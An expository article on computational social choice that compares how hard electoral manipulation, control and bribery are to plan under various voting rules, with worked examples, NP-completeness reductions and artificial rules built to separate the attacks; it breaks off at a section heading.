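# Why electoral control and manipulation can differ in complexity, and what the differences show

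## Manipulation, control and how their difficulty is compared

Computational social choice, a field shared by computer science and economics, studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions and how much computation this takes. Cheating in elections is one of its oldest subjects. In manipulation, voters cast ballots that misstate their preferences. In control, the organiser of the election, usually called the chair, changes who votes or who stands but leaves every ballot as it is. In bribery, a related attack, an outsider chooses up to k voters and rewrites their ballots. The difficulty of an attack under a given voting rule is how much computation the attacker needs to find a plan that works or to learn that none exists. Manipulation and control often differ in difficulty. Under some rules, a computer can plan a manipulation quickly, but nobody knows a fast method for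 planning control. Under other rules, the reverse is true.

### Elections and voting rules

An election consists of a finite set C of candidates and a list V of ballots. Under most rules, a ballot ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. The list does not include voters' names, and if twenty voters submit the same ranking, it appears twenty times. A voting rule is a function that takes C and V and returns the set of winners, which may contain several candidates or none.

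*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) calls scoring rules the most important class of election systems. A scoring rule for m candidates is a list of m numbers that never increase from left to right. Each ballot gives the first number to the candidate it ranks first, the second number to the candidate it ranks second, and so on, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Plurality uses (1, 0, ..., 0), so only first places count. Veto uses (1, ..., 1, 0), so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. Under t-approval, each ballot gives one point to each of its top t candidates, and Borda uses (m−1, m−2, ..., 0).

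Approval voting falls outside this class because voters do not rank the candidates. Each voter approves or disapproves of every candidate, with no limit on the number of approvals, and the candidates with the most approvals win. Condorcet's rule uses rankings but no points. A candidate wins if and only if, in each one-to-one comparison with a rival, more than half the voters prefer that candidate. At most one candidate can win, and sometimes none does.

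Four ballots are enough to pull these rules apart. Let the candidates be a, b and p, and let the voters rank them

- a > b > p
- a > p > b
- b > p > a
- p > b > a

| Rule | Count | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a 2, b 1, p 1 | a |
| Veto | a 2, b 3, p 3 | b and p |
| Borda | a 4, b 4, p 4 | a, b and p |
| Condorcet | every pairwise contest ends 2–2 | none |
| Approval, if the first voter approves only a and the rest approve their top two | a 2, b 2, p 3 | p |

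### From whether to how hard

The study of manipulation as a computing problem began as a response to an impossibility theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently. The theorem covers every voting rule that always returns exactly one winner and under which at least three candidates can win. Unless such a rule has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, there is some election in which a voter who knows the other ballots can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. For example, under Borda, if two voters rank c > b > d > a and Alice ranks a > b > c > d, c wins with 7 points to b's 6. If Alice instead writes b > a > d > c, b wins by 7 points to 6, and Alice prefers b to c. The later Duggan–Schwartz theorem extends the result to rules that can return several winners.

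The theorem establishes that such elections exist, but not how common they are or how a voter would find the right ballot. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) studied the search for that ballot in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*. They posed the problem of deciding whether one last voter, given everyone else's ballots, can cast a ballot that makes a chosen candidate a winner.

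For many familiar rules, a simple greedy procedure determines whether a manipulator can make a chosen candidate, p, win. The manipulator ranks p first, then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining candidate who would not overtake p, and gives up if there is none. The procedure works for every rule that scores candidates so that no candidate's score rises when a voter ranks them above fewer rivals.

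The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure gets stuck although a winning ballot exists. Let u be the unplaced candidate ranked highest on that ballot. If u took the next place, every candidate below u would also be below u on the winning ballot, so u's score would be no higher than it is there. On the winning ballot u does not beat p, and p's score is at least as high when p is ranked first. So the procedure could have placed u next, which contradicts its being stuck. Plurality and Borda meet the condition, as does Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by pairwise victories minus pairwise defeats.

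Bartholdi and colleagues then found a rule on which the greedy method fails. Second-order Copeland breaks ties in the Copeland score by adding up, for each tied candidate, the scores of the rivals that candidate defeated. Chess federations used tie-breaks of this kind. Under this rule, a voter who raises one candidate's score also helps everyone who has beaten that candidate, so the voter cannot settle each place on the ballot separately. They proved that planning a manipulation under this rule is NP-complete, even for a single voter, so no fast general method for it is known. They hoped that a rule could therefore be open to manipulation in principle but safe from it in practice, though they conceded that their result concerns worst cases. Researchers have disputed how much protection this gives ever since.

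Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, drafted in December 1987 and published in 1992, extended the idea to the chair, who can add, delete or partition either candidates or voters. In a partition, the chair splits them into two groups for a first round, and the winners go on to a final. The paper also supplied the terms the field still uses. A rule is immune to a type of control if the chair can never succeed by it, vulnerable if the chair can always work out quickly whether and how to succeed, and resistant if working that out is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

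Plurality turned out to be resistant to every type of candidate control they considered and vulnerable to every type of voter control. The results for Condorcet's rule were nearly the reverse. It is immune to adding candidates, vulnerable to deleting and partitioning them, and resistant to every type of voter control. They explain the difference by whether the effects of the chair's changes depend on one another. Under plurality, an extra voter adds one point to one candidate regardless of who else joins, so the chair only needs to count. An extra candidate takes first places from others in a way that depends on which other candidates are added. Under Condorcet's rule, adding or removing candidates doesn't change the pairwise contests between the others, but one extra voter can tip several contests at once, and the next voter can tip them back.

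### The two attack problems

Most comparisons of manipulation with control use the same two problems. *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) defines both, for a fixed voting rule, as follows.

*Coalitional manipulation*

- Given: a set C of candidates, the list V of ballots from the voters outside the coalition, a number r of manipulators whose ballots are still blank, and a candidate p.
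- Question: can the manipulators fill in the r blank ballots so that p is a winner when these ballots and V are counted together?

*Control by adding voters*

- Given: a set C of candidates, the list V of registered ballots, a second list U of unregistered ballots over the same candidates, a candidate p and a limit k.
- Question: can the chair choose at most k ballots from U so that p is a winner when these ballots and V are counted together?

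Each problem has a destructive version, in which the attacker wants to stop p from winning. In both problems, the attacker knows every ballot in advance. This is rarely true of real elections, but Bartholdi and colleagues assumed it deliberately, because if planning an attack is hard even with perfect information, the difficulty does not come from a lack of information.

The examples of both attacks use the four ballots from the table, counted by plurality. Candidate a leads with two first places, while b and p have one each. With one manipulator (r = 1), the answer is yes, because the ballot p > b > a ties p with a at two points. The order of b and a below p makes no difference.

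Now suppose the same four ballots are registered and three people are unregistered, with ballots b > p > a, a > p > b and p > a > b. With k = 1, the chair can add the third ballot, which makes a and p tie on two points, so the answer is again yes. Without that third person in the pool, the answer is no for every k, because both remaining people rank p second and the chair cannot move p up on their ballots.

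Both plurality problems can be solved by counting. Let d be the number of first places by which p trails the leader. The manipulators do best by all putting p first, which succeeds exactly if d ≤ r. The chair succeeds exactly if d ≤ k and the pool holds at least d ballots with p on top.

The example depends on the fact that manipulators may write any ballot they like, while the chair must pick from ballots that already exist. The input also fixes the number of manipulators, so only their ballots remain to be chosen, whereas the chair decides which voters to add and may add fewer than the limit allows. With twenty candidates, a single manipulator has about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings. With a pool of forty voters, the chair has about 138 billion ways of adding exactly twenty. These numbers alone don't make either problem hard, since under plurality both attackers can skip the search and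 count votes. The difficulty depends on whether the voting rule allows a shortcut, and a shortcut for choosing rankings may not help with choosing voters.

A comparison of the two attacks needs a single convention for ties. In the example, p only ties for first place, and one manipulator would not be enough if p had to win alone. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that the literature split on this from the start, because p could tie for first in the 1989 manipulation paper but had to be the only winner in the control paper, and later authors mostly followed whichever paper founded their own topic. Mixing the two conventions could make a difference in tie-handling look like a difference between the attacks. Fitzsimmons and colleagues let p tie in both problems, and the same convention applies below unless stated otherwise.

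### P, NP-completeness and reductions

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input, and each particular input is called an instance. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the length n of the input. The class NP contains the decision problems whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time, given a proposed solution. Manipulation and control by adding voters are both in NP whenever the rule's winners can be computed in polynomial time, because checking a proposed solution means counting one election. The proposed solution is the manipulators' filled-in ballots for manipulation and the list of added voters for control.

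Partition is a problem in NP. An instance is a list of positive whole numbers, and the question is whether they can be split into two groups with equal sums. For 2, 6, 7 and 11 the answer is yes, since 2 + 11 = 6 + 7. If the 11 is changed to a 9, the answer is no, because the total is 24 and no group adds up to 12. Four numbers are quick to check, but each additional number doubles the number of possible splits. The difficulty depends on the numbers being large. If they are small, one can tabulate every reachable sum and read off the answer, in time proportional to the total. But a hundred-digit number takes up only a hundred places in the input, and the table for it would be too long to write down.

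Exact cover by 3-sets contains no large numbers at all. An instance is a set of 3q elements and a collection of three-element subsets, and the question is whether some q of the subsets cover every element exactly once. Take the numbers 1 to 12, so that q = 4, and the subsets

{1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}, {9, 10, 11}, {10, 11, 12}.

The answer is yes, and the only solution is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}, {10, 11, 12}. Without {4, 5, 6} the answer is no, because no other subset contains 6.

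A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the yes-or-no answer. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Partition and exact cover by 3-sets are both NP-complete. To prove that a new problem in NP is NP-complete, it is enough to reduce one known NP-complete problem to it. The reduction must go from the known problem to the new one, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the known one.

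The control paper contains a reduction of this kind, from exact cover by 3-sets to control by adding voters under Condorcet's rule. For the instance above, the candidates are p and the numbers 1 to 12. There is one registered voter, who ranks all twelve numbers above p. For each of the six subsets there is one unregistered voter, who ranks the subset's three members first, then p, then the other numbers. The limit k is 4.

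Suppose the chair adds the four voters who match the exact cover. For each number, two voters then rank it above p, the registered voter and the added voter whose subset contains it. The other three voters prefer p, so p beats every number 3–2 and wins.

No other choice of added voters works. If the subsets of two added voters share a number, at least three voters prefer that number to p, and at most two prefer p to it. If the chair adds one, two or three voters, at least two voters prefer each number in the added voters' subsets to p, and at most two prefer p, so p has no strict majority. If the chair adds nobody, p loses every contest. The chair therefore succeeds exactly when four of the subsets cover the twelve numbers without overlap. For 3q elements, the same construction uses q − 3 registered voters and lets the chair add up to q voters. A fast method for this control problem would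 therefore solve exact cover by 3-sets, and through it every problem in NP.

### What a complexity separation asserts

Manipulation is easy under Condorcet's rule. Whether p wins depends only on how many voters prefer p to each rival, so every manipulator should rank p first, and the order of the others does not affect p's chances. A single count of the votes then shows whether manipulation can succeed. Condorcet's rule is thus a first example of a complexity separation, a voting rule for which one attack problem (here manipulation) is in P and another (here control by adding voters) is NP-complete.

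If one attack is easy and the other is NP-hard, the easiness result is unconditional because a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but the hardness result rules out such an algorithm only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm, including manipulation and control for every rule whose winners can be computed in polynomial time, and the contrast would disappear.

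Whether P equals NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes tens of thousands of problems that reduce to one another, so that either all of them have fast methods or none does. He believes that P and NP differ and does not expect to live to see a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) a day later. The update discusses recent announcements on two other prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, but none on P versus NP.

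In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes two proofs that VP differs from VNP, which the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, and researchers had long regarded the question of whether they differ as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson put his own confidence that P differs from NP at 96%.

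Another recent result changes how one should read the older voting papers. Bartholdi and colleagues wrote in the control paper that NP-complete problems apparently take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis formalizes this belief for 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. It states that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number n of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of n. The algorithm still does not run in polynomial time, so the refutation leaves P versus NP open and complexity separations unchanged.

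The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) has also not given anyone a practical way to cheat in an election. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's separate refutation is an exhaustive search until the input reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

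## Three views of what the separations show

Under Condorcet's rule, a manipulator can plan with a single count of the votes, while control by adding voters is NP-complete. Researchers accept such separations but interpret them differently. Some treat NP-hardness as a defence, so a separation tells a designer which attacks a rule withstands. Sceptics reply that NP-hardness describes the worst cases and may not hinder an attacker in an ordinary election. Others set aside the question of defence and use separations to study how the attack problems relate to one another. A researcher can hold more than one of these views. In 2010 the computer scientist Piotr Faliszewski co-wrote both an article that presents hardness as a defence and a survey that questions that view.

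### Hardness as a defence against particular attacks

In their 1989 paper on manipulation, Bartholdi and colleagues wrote that methods of social choice should be "easy to use but hard to abuse". They compared this with cryptography, where the intended reader must be able to decipher a message easily but an eavesdropper must not. Likewise, a voting rule should let officials find the winner in polynomial time but give a manipulator no fast way to exploit the other ballots.

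Bartholdi and colleagues also answered the objection that NP-completeness concerns only the worst cases. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness, since it doesn't show how common manipulable elections are, so anyone worried by the theorem has some reason to be reassured by the hardness result. One could instead count how often an attack is possible, but in their control paper they objected that this requires a probability distribution over elections, which a proof of NP-hardness does not. Scholars often choose the usual distributions for convenience, and nobody can justify them as models of real elections. Bartholdi and colleagues proposed that anyone who compares voting rules should routinely ask how much effort it takes to control an election under each.

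Computational hardness protects an election only if the attacker's problem is the hard one. In 1876 Lewis Carroll proposed a rule that elects whoever needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Finding the winner under this rule is NP-hard, which *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) treats as a glaring flaw.

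Their article argues for choosing a voting rule by the attacks one fears. Each type of control corresponds to something that happens around real elections. Adding voters corresponds to registration drives and vans that take elderly people to the polls, deleting voters to vote suppression, adding candidates to the recruitment of spoilers, and partition, loosely, to gerrymandering. Few elections face all of these equally. If a society closes its membership roll months before a vote but lets its officers strike candidates off the ballot, plurality is resistant to control by deleting candidates and Condorcet's rule is vulnerable to it. If the statutes instead fix the slate but let the officers admit members, Condorcet's rule is resistant and plurality is vulnerable.

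Faliszewski and colleagues advise designers to treat computational resistance as one factor among many, and to look in particular at the attacks they most need to stop. Copeland's rule, with half a point for a tied contest, is resistant to every constructive type of control in their comparison. But a chair who only wants to keep one candidate from winning can plan candidate control under it in polynomial time. Researchers have built a rule that is resistant to all 22 standard types of control, constructive and destructive, and still lets officials compute the winners quickly. It applies different underlying rules to different elections, and Faliszewski and colleagues concede that it lacks the transparency voters reasonably expect.

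In *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs* (2012), Parkes and Xia went further and recommended a rule on these grounds. Ranked pairs fixes the results of pairwise contests in order of margin, largest first, skipping any result that contradicts those already fixed. The candidate at the top of the final ranking wins. Under Schulze's rule, a chain of pairwise results is as strong as its weakest link. Candidate a wins if, for every rival b, the strongest chain from a to b is at least as strong as the strongest chain from b to a.

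Schulze's rule and ranked pairs both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and both satisfy many other properties that theorists want, so the usual criteria hardly distinguish them. Schulze's rule has many users, including the Wikimedia Foundation and the Debian project, while ranked pairs has few. Parkes and Xia used complexity to distinguish the two rules. Under ranked pairs, every attack they examined is NP-hard to plan, whereas under Schulze's rule a single manipulator can find a winning ballot in polynomial time. They had to examine each attack separately because, in general, nobody knew how to infer resistance to one from resistance to another.

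They conceded that NP-hardness is a worst-case notion and that manipulators will usually find their task easy under either rule. But they argued that a worst-case barrier is still better than none, and that nobody had yet analysed the average case for the other attacks. This modest argument requires only that the two rules are otherwise about equal, and that hardness may do some good and does no harm.

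### What a worst-case result leaves open

An attacker needs a method that works for the election at hand, not for every election. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) illustrates this with Partition, the NP-complete problem of splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums. Partition is easy when the numbers are small. When they are large, a fast method can still get as close to an equal split as one likes, though closer splits take longer. The problem therefore rarely causes trouble in practice, and the same could be true of manipulation. According to the survey, the danger is most pressing in elections where programs vote on their owners' behalf, because a program can run a long search before every vote.

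In *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) offered an explanation for why all attempts to design a rule that is usually hard to manipulate had failed. Three years earlier, they had shown that adding a preliminary round can make manipulation by a single voter NP-hard. Their 2006 explanation assumes that a large share of manipulable elections have two properties. Roughly speaking, moving a candidate up on the manipulators' ballots does not hurt that candidate, and the manipulators could make either of exactly two candidates win. In such an election, the manipulators can rank the candidate they want first and the other possible winner last. If that fails, nothing else will work, so they don't need to search for better ballots. Someone who defends NP-hardness as a barrier to manipulation can still deny that most manipulable elections have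 these properties, and Faliszewski and Procaccia call the limit of two possible winners the more controversial assumption.

Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, argued that theory should be supplemented with experiments. Theorems about typical elections often assume that all rankings are equally likely, whereas real voters' preferences tend to resemble one another. Complexity results also describe how the work grows as elections become larger without limit, but real elections are limited in size, and the constants these results leave out can determine whether a computation is quick or impractical.

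Walsh tested several rules, including the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots on to their next choice. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin had described it as apparently the only rule in actual use that is computationally resistant to manipulation. Walsh found almost all of his test elections computationally easy. Palash Dey reviewed the later work in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) and concluded that the computational barrier is ineffective against manipulation in many settings.

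If NP-completeness is a poor guide to ordinary elections, a separation is a poor guide to which of two attacks somebody could carry out. Bartholdi and colleagues noticed an example of this in their own results. Under plurality, candidate control is NP-complete and voter control is in P, but elections usually have far fewer candidates than voters, so the two could take similar amounts of computation. With five possible spoilers, for example, a chair with a computer can count the votes for all 32 ways of choosing which spoilers to add.

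Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012), in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, made a similar point about ranked pairs in the same year that Parkes and Xia recommended it. Their algorithms for bribery, manipulation and control run in time that is a polynomial of fixed degree in the size of the election, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of candidates. These attacks on ranked pairs therefore become hard only as the number of candidates grows. The algorithms may still be impractical, because fixed-parameter tractability does not limit how fast the extra factor grows, and it may be enormous even for a modest number of candidates.

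The sceptics' evidence also has gaps. Most of it concerns manipulation, so it is less relevant to separations in which control is the hard problem. The broadest theorem Faliszewski and Procaccia could cite assumes that every ballot is a uniformly random ranking, and they concluded that the question was not yet settled.

*More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) also cites a theoretical limit on heuristics in reply to their success. Unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above P and NP, collapses, every polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem makes more than a subexponential number of errors as inputs grow. Most theorists expect that it does not collapse. This limit is compatible with the sceptic's view, because errors can be numerous and still rare. A heuristic that failed on 2^100 of the 2^1000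 inputs that are 1,000 bits long would be wrong on only one in 2^900.

### Separations as a map

Erdélyi and colleagues had a practical reason to ask whether hardness is desirable. They thought the standard model of partition was unrealistic because it lets a chair divide a state of 100 million people into one district with three voters and another with everybody else. In one of their new models, equipartition, the two parts may differ in size by at most one. This requirement sometimes changed a problem's complexity. Under a variant of Condorcet's rule that lets a candidate win despite tied contests, it moved a partition problem from P to NP-complete. Under a rule that they built for the purpose, it moved one from NP-complete to P.

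They argued that whether a rise in complexity is an improvement depends on a person's goal. Someone who wants to protect an election should welcome NP-hardness. A campaign strategist should prefer a polynomial-time algorithm, and so should a planner who uses an election problem to model something else, such as using bribery to model the allocation of limited resources.

Some colleagues had told them that fast algorithms could help people rig elections. They replied that open inquiry is the right approach, as it is in cryptography. If each rule's weaknesses are public, dishonest people are not the only ones who know them, and those choosing a rule can avoid the weaknesses they fear. The comparison with cryptography, which had served in 1989 as an argument for hardness, here supports publishing results whether a problem turns out to be easy or hard.

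The attack models give further reason to doubt that hardness is always welcome. A registration drive is a form of control by adding voters, and its organisers may have every right to plan it well. Parkes and Xia point out that bribery is closely related to computing the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots whose alteration would change the result. Auditors use the margin to decide how many ballots to recheck, so a rule that makes bribery hard to plan may also make audits harder. A defender of hardness can answer that auditors work after the count and have time for a long computation, while an attacker has to act before it. Still, the case for ranked pairs relies too heavily on the assumption that hardness does no harm.

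Researchers who are neutral about hardness still want to know what causes it. In their 2006 survey, Faliszewski and colleagues said their ultimate goal was a simple criterion for telling which voting rules are easy and which are hard for a given problem, instead of analyzing the rules one by one. A separation serves that goal even if no attacker ever meets a hard instance. When one attack is easy and another is hard under the same rule, something that only the hard attack involves must cause the difference. Bartholdi and colleagues gave an explanation of this kind for plurality and Condorcet's rule, namely that control tends to be hard when the effects of the chair's changes depend on one another.

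Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, criticised the practice of counting how many attacks each rule resists. The standard list has 44 types of control, counting constructive and destructive aims and both conventions for ties, and for years researchers had been in something of a race to find rules with many resistances. In 2020 Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton discovered that seven pairs of these types are the same problem, so under any rule, in any election, the chair can succeed by both types in such a pair or by neither.

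A score card that lists two identical control types counts one defence twice. Researchers had also done the same work twice to fill it in. Carleton and colleagues compare them to a professor who spends many years classifying problems as complete for NP, coNP or cocoNP without noticing that cocoNP is the same class as NP. The class coNP contains the complements of the problems in NP, with yes and no answers exchanged, so taking complements again gives back NP.

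Two control problems with the same input format collapse if they have the same answer on every input. Otherwise they separate, and this set separation is weaker than a complexity separation. For example, suppose three voters rank a > b > p, a > b > p and p > a > b under plurality. If the chair may delete one voter, deleting one of the first two makes p tie with a. If the chair may instead delete one candidate other than p, p still loses, because deleting a gives b two first places and deleting b leaves a with two. So deleting voters and deleting candidates are different problems under plurality.

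When two problems separate, meaning that they differ as sets, it does not show that they differ in difficulty. For example, constructive and destructive control by deleting voters separate under plurality, but both are in P. Problems that collapse are the same set, so they have the same complexity. Two problems with the same input format that differ in complexity must therefore separate. This comparison does not apply to manipulation and control by adding voters, because their input formats differ.

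Researchers first separated types of control with counterexamples that they built by hand or found by computer search. In *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) instead looked for general conditions on a voting rule that imply whole groups of separations. They applied these conditions to seven rules, including Schulze's rule and ranked pairs, and most of the 1,901 new separations they report follow from the conditions. They also proved that no constructive type of control coincides with a destructive one under any voting rule.

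### Where the views part

If hardness of one attack implied hardness of the others, a designer could prove that a voting rule resists one attack and infer the rest, without having to consider each attack separately when choosing a rule. The rules studied by 2010 suggested some regularity, and Faliszewski and Procaccia report the intuition that bribery is harder than manipulation. But they also mention an artificial rule under which manipulation is NP-complete and bribery is in P.

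For mapping how the problems are related in complexity, that one artificial rule is enough, because unless P = NP it rules out a general theorem that hardness of manipulation implies hardness of bribery. Someone choosing a rule for a real organisation learns little from it, because nobody would adopt it, and needs to know whether separations occur in the rules that people use.

Some links between attacks do hold for every rule. Suppose each voter has a price and the briber has a budget. Faliszewski and Procaccia explain that manipulation is then a special case of bribery, because one can set the manipulators' prices very low and everyone else's above the budget. A rule that is easy to bribe in this sense is therefore easy to manipulate. For a designer, such a link means that a rule with one weakness also has another. For the map, it rules out a separation. The link between manipulation and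 control is less obvious, since an attacker who uses control has no blank ballots to fill in.

A score card also rates each attack separately, but real attackers can combine them. An organiser who can recruit voters may also have a few friends who will vote as instructed. Two attacks that are easy separately may or may not be easy together. Under a rule that makes one attack easy and the other hard, the organiser might get what they want from the easy one alone, and resistance to the hard one would then offer no protection.

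The sceptics' case depends most on how common the hard instances are. Bartholdi and colleagues declined to conclude that typical elections are hard to control because "we do not know what a typical election is". Evidence that hard instances are rare would weaken the claim that complexity protects elections, but it would not change the separations, which concern worst-case complexity. Researchers would also have to gather this evidence separately for each attack, since a heuristic for choosing ballots need not help in choosing voters.

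## Does hardness of one attack force hardness of the other? Rules built to show that it does not

A rule that makes manipulation hard does not always make bribery hard, even though bribers and manipulators both win by writing ballots. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, used this similarity to reduce a version of manipulation to bribery for scoring rules with weighted ballots. They also proved that the approach does not work in every setting, using the artificial rule that Faliszewski and Procaccia mention in their survey. The same rule also separates manipulation from voter control.

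### Ballots that carry a puzzle

The construction starts from any NP-complete problem whose instances are strings of bits. Each yes-instance x has a witness y, a second string that proves the answer is yes. A fast program called the checker tests proposed witnesses. For exact cover by 3-sets, x would list the subsets and y would name the ones that form the cover. The construction needs x and y to be equally long, which padding can always ensure.

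To encode bits in a ranking, we number the candidates 1 to m in alphabetical order and split the ballot into pairs: first and second place, third and fourth place, and so on. A pair counts as 1 if the lower number comes first and as 0 otherwise. With six candidates, the ballot 1 > 2 > 4 > 3 > 5 > 6 has the pairs 1 > 2, 4 > 3 and 5 > 6, so it encodes 101. Of the 720 possible rankings, 90 encode each of the eight three-bit strings.

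If a ballot's first bit is 1, the remaining bits are an instance, so 101 encodes the instance 01. If the first bit is 0, the remaining bits are a proposed witness, so 010 encodes the proposed witness 10.

Under this rule, either all candidates win or none do. They all win if there are exactly three ballots and one of two conditions holds:

- Agreement: all three strings begin with the same bit.
- Solution: exactly one string begins with 1, and at least one of the other two carries a genuine witness for its instance.

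Officials can compute the result quickly, because they only have to decode three ballots and run the checker at most twice.

### Why one manipulator faces an NP-complete problem

The reduction takes an instance x and produces an election with 2(|x| + 1) candidates, where |x| is the length of x. Two voters have already cast their ballots, one encoding x and the other encoding an all-zero witness. The third voter is the manipulator. Before building the election, the reduction runs the checker on the all-zero witness. If that witness is valid, x is a yes-instance, and the reduction outputs a fixed election that a manipulator can win.

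For x = 01, the two ballots are 1 > 2 > 4 > 3 > 5 > 6, which encodes 101, and 2 > 1 > 4 > 3 > 6 > 5, which encodes 000. Suppose that the only genuine witness for 01 is 10. The manipulator's options are then:

| String on the manipulator's ballot | Result |
|---|---|
| 100, 101, 110 or 111 | two strings begin with 1 and one with 0, so nobody wins |
| 000, 001 or 011 | the proposed witness is false, so nobody wins |
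| 010 | the proposed witness is genuine, so everybody wins |

The manipulator can therefore make candidate 1 win by casting 2 > 1 > 3 > 4 > 6 > 5. If 01 had no witness, no ballot would work. The two existing ballots begin with different bits, so the manipulator cannot make the ballots agree and has to find a witness.

The same holds for every x, so a fast method for manipulation would solve the NP-complete problem. Manipulation is also in NP, since a proposed ballot is quick to check. It is therefore NP-complete, even with one manipulator and two other voters. For a 100-bit instance, the election has 202 candidates and the manipulator has about 10^30 possible witnesses to consider.

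### Why a briber does not

A briber facing three ballots never has to search for a witness. If the three strings do not all begin with the same bit, one has a different first bit from the other two. The briber pays that voter to swap the first two candidates on the ballot, which flips the first bit, and everybody wins because the first bits now agree. One bribe is always enough when there are three voters, and no number of bribes helps when there are more or fewer. If the limit k is zero, the briber only has to determine who wins the election as it stands. Bribery is therefore in P.

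The three-ballot rule is easy to bribe when every voter costs the same, because the briber can choose whose ballot to rewrite, including the one that contains the puzzle. Prices can take this freedom away by making some voters too expensive to bribe. Manipulation is a special case of bribery with prices, and it is NP-hard for this rule, so bribery is also NP-hard when prices differ.

Faliszewski and colleagues also cover the case where p must be the only winner. They change the rule so that only the alphabetically first candidate can win, and they use that candidate as p in the reduction.

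### Voter control under the same rule

The theorem does not mention control. What follows is a deduction from the definition of the rule.

A candidate can win only when exactly three ballots are counted. A chair who adds voters must bring the total to three, and can try every way of doing so. If nobody has registered and the pool holds 40 ballots, there are 9,880 sets of three. If two voters have registered, as in the reduction above, the chair needs one more ballot and has at most 40 elections to check. The number of attempts grows no faster than the cube of the pool's size, so control by adding voters is in P. Deleting voters works the same way, except that the chair tries each set of three ballots to keep. Partition of voters is even easier. All voters take part in the final round, so nobody can win unless there are exactly three voters, who can split into two groups in only four ways.

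Under this rule, manipulation is NP-complete, but every type of constructive voter control is in P because only three ballots can count, which keeps the chair's search short.

### A rule with the roles reversed

Condorcet's rule is easy to manipulate and hard to control by adding voters, but an artificial example is still useful because it isolates the cause. The following rule was made for this text and does not come from a published paper.

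Let the candidates in alphabetical order be c₀, c₁, ..., cₙ, and suppose the name of c₀ encodes a Boolean formula with variables x₁ to xₙ. The variable xᵢ is true exactly when at least one ballot ranks cᵢ first. Everybody wins if these values satisfy the formula or if some ballot lists all the candidates in alphabetical order. Otherwise nobody wins. If the name of c₀ does not encode such a formula, everybody wins exactly when some ballot is in alphabetical order. Computing the winners takes polynomial time.

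Manipulation is trivial under this rule. A single manipulator can make every candidate win, including p, by casting the alphabetical ballot. If there are no manipulators, counting the votes once shows whether p wins.

Control by adding voters is NP-complete. It is in NP because the rule's winners are quick to compute. Hardness follows by a reduction from satisfiability. Given a formula with n variables, let p be a candidate whose name encodes it, and let c₁, …, cₙ be candidates whose names sort after p, for example p's name followed by a number. There are no registered voters. The pool of voters who can be added has one ballot for each variable xᵢ, ranking cᵢ first and the others below in alphabetical order, and the chair may add up to k = n of them. No ballot in the pool is alphabetical, because none has p on top, so the chair can succeed only by satisfying the formula. Each set of added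 voters corresponds to one assignment, in which xᵢ is true exactly if its ballot was added. The chair can therefore succeed exactly if the formula is satisfiable.

For a small case, let p, q, r and s be the candidates and let p's name encode

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁) and (not x₂ or x₃).

The pool contains q > p > r > s, r > p > q > s and s > p > q > r. Of the chair's eight possible choices, the only one that works is to add the second and third ballots and leave out the first. A manipulator would simply cast p > q > r > s.

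Here the manipulator can cast a ballot that secures the result it wants. The chair has no such option because it cannot write ballots. Encoding a formula in a candidate's name is an established technique, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues use it for elections in which a chair and a manipulator work against each other. In one of their rules, the chair's choice of voters sets half of the formula's variables and the manipulator's ballot sets the other half.

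### Knowing that an attack exists and finding it

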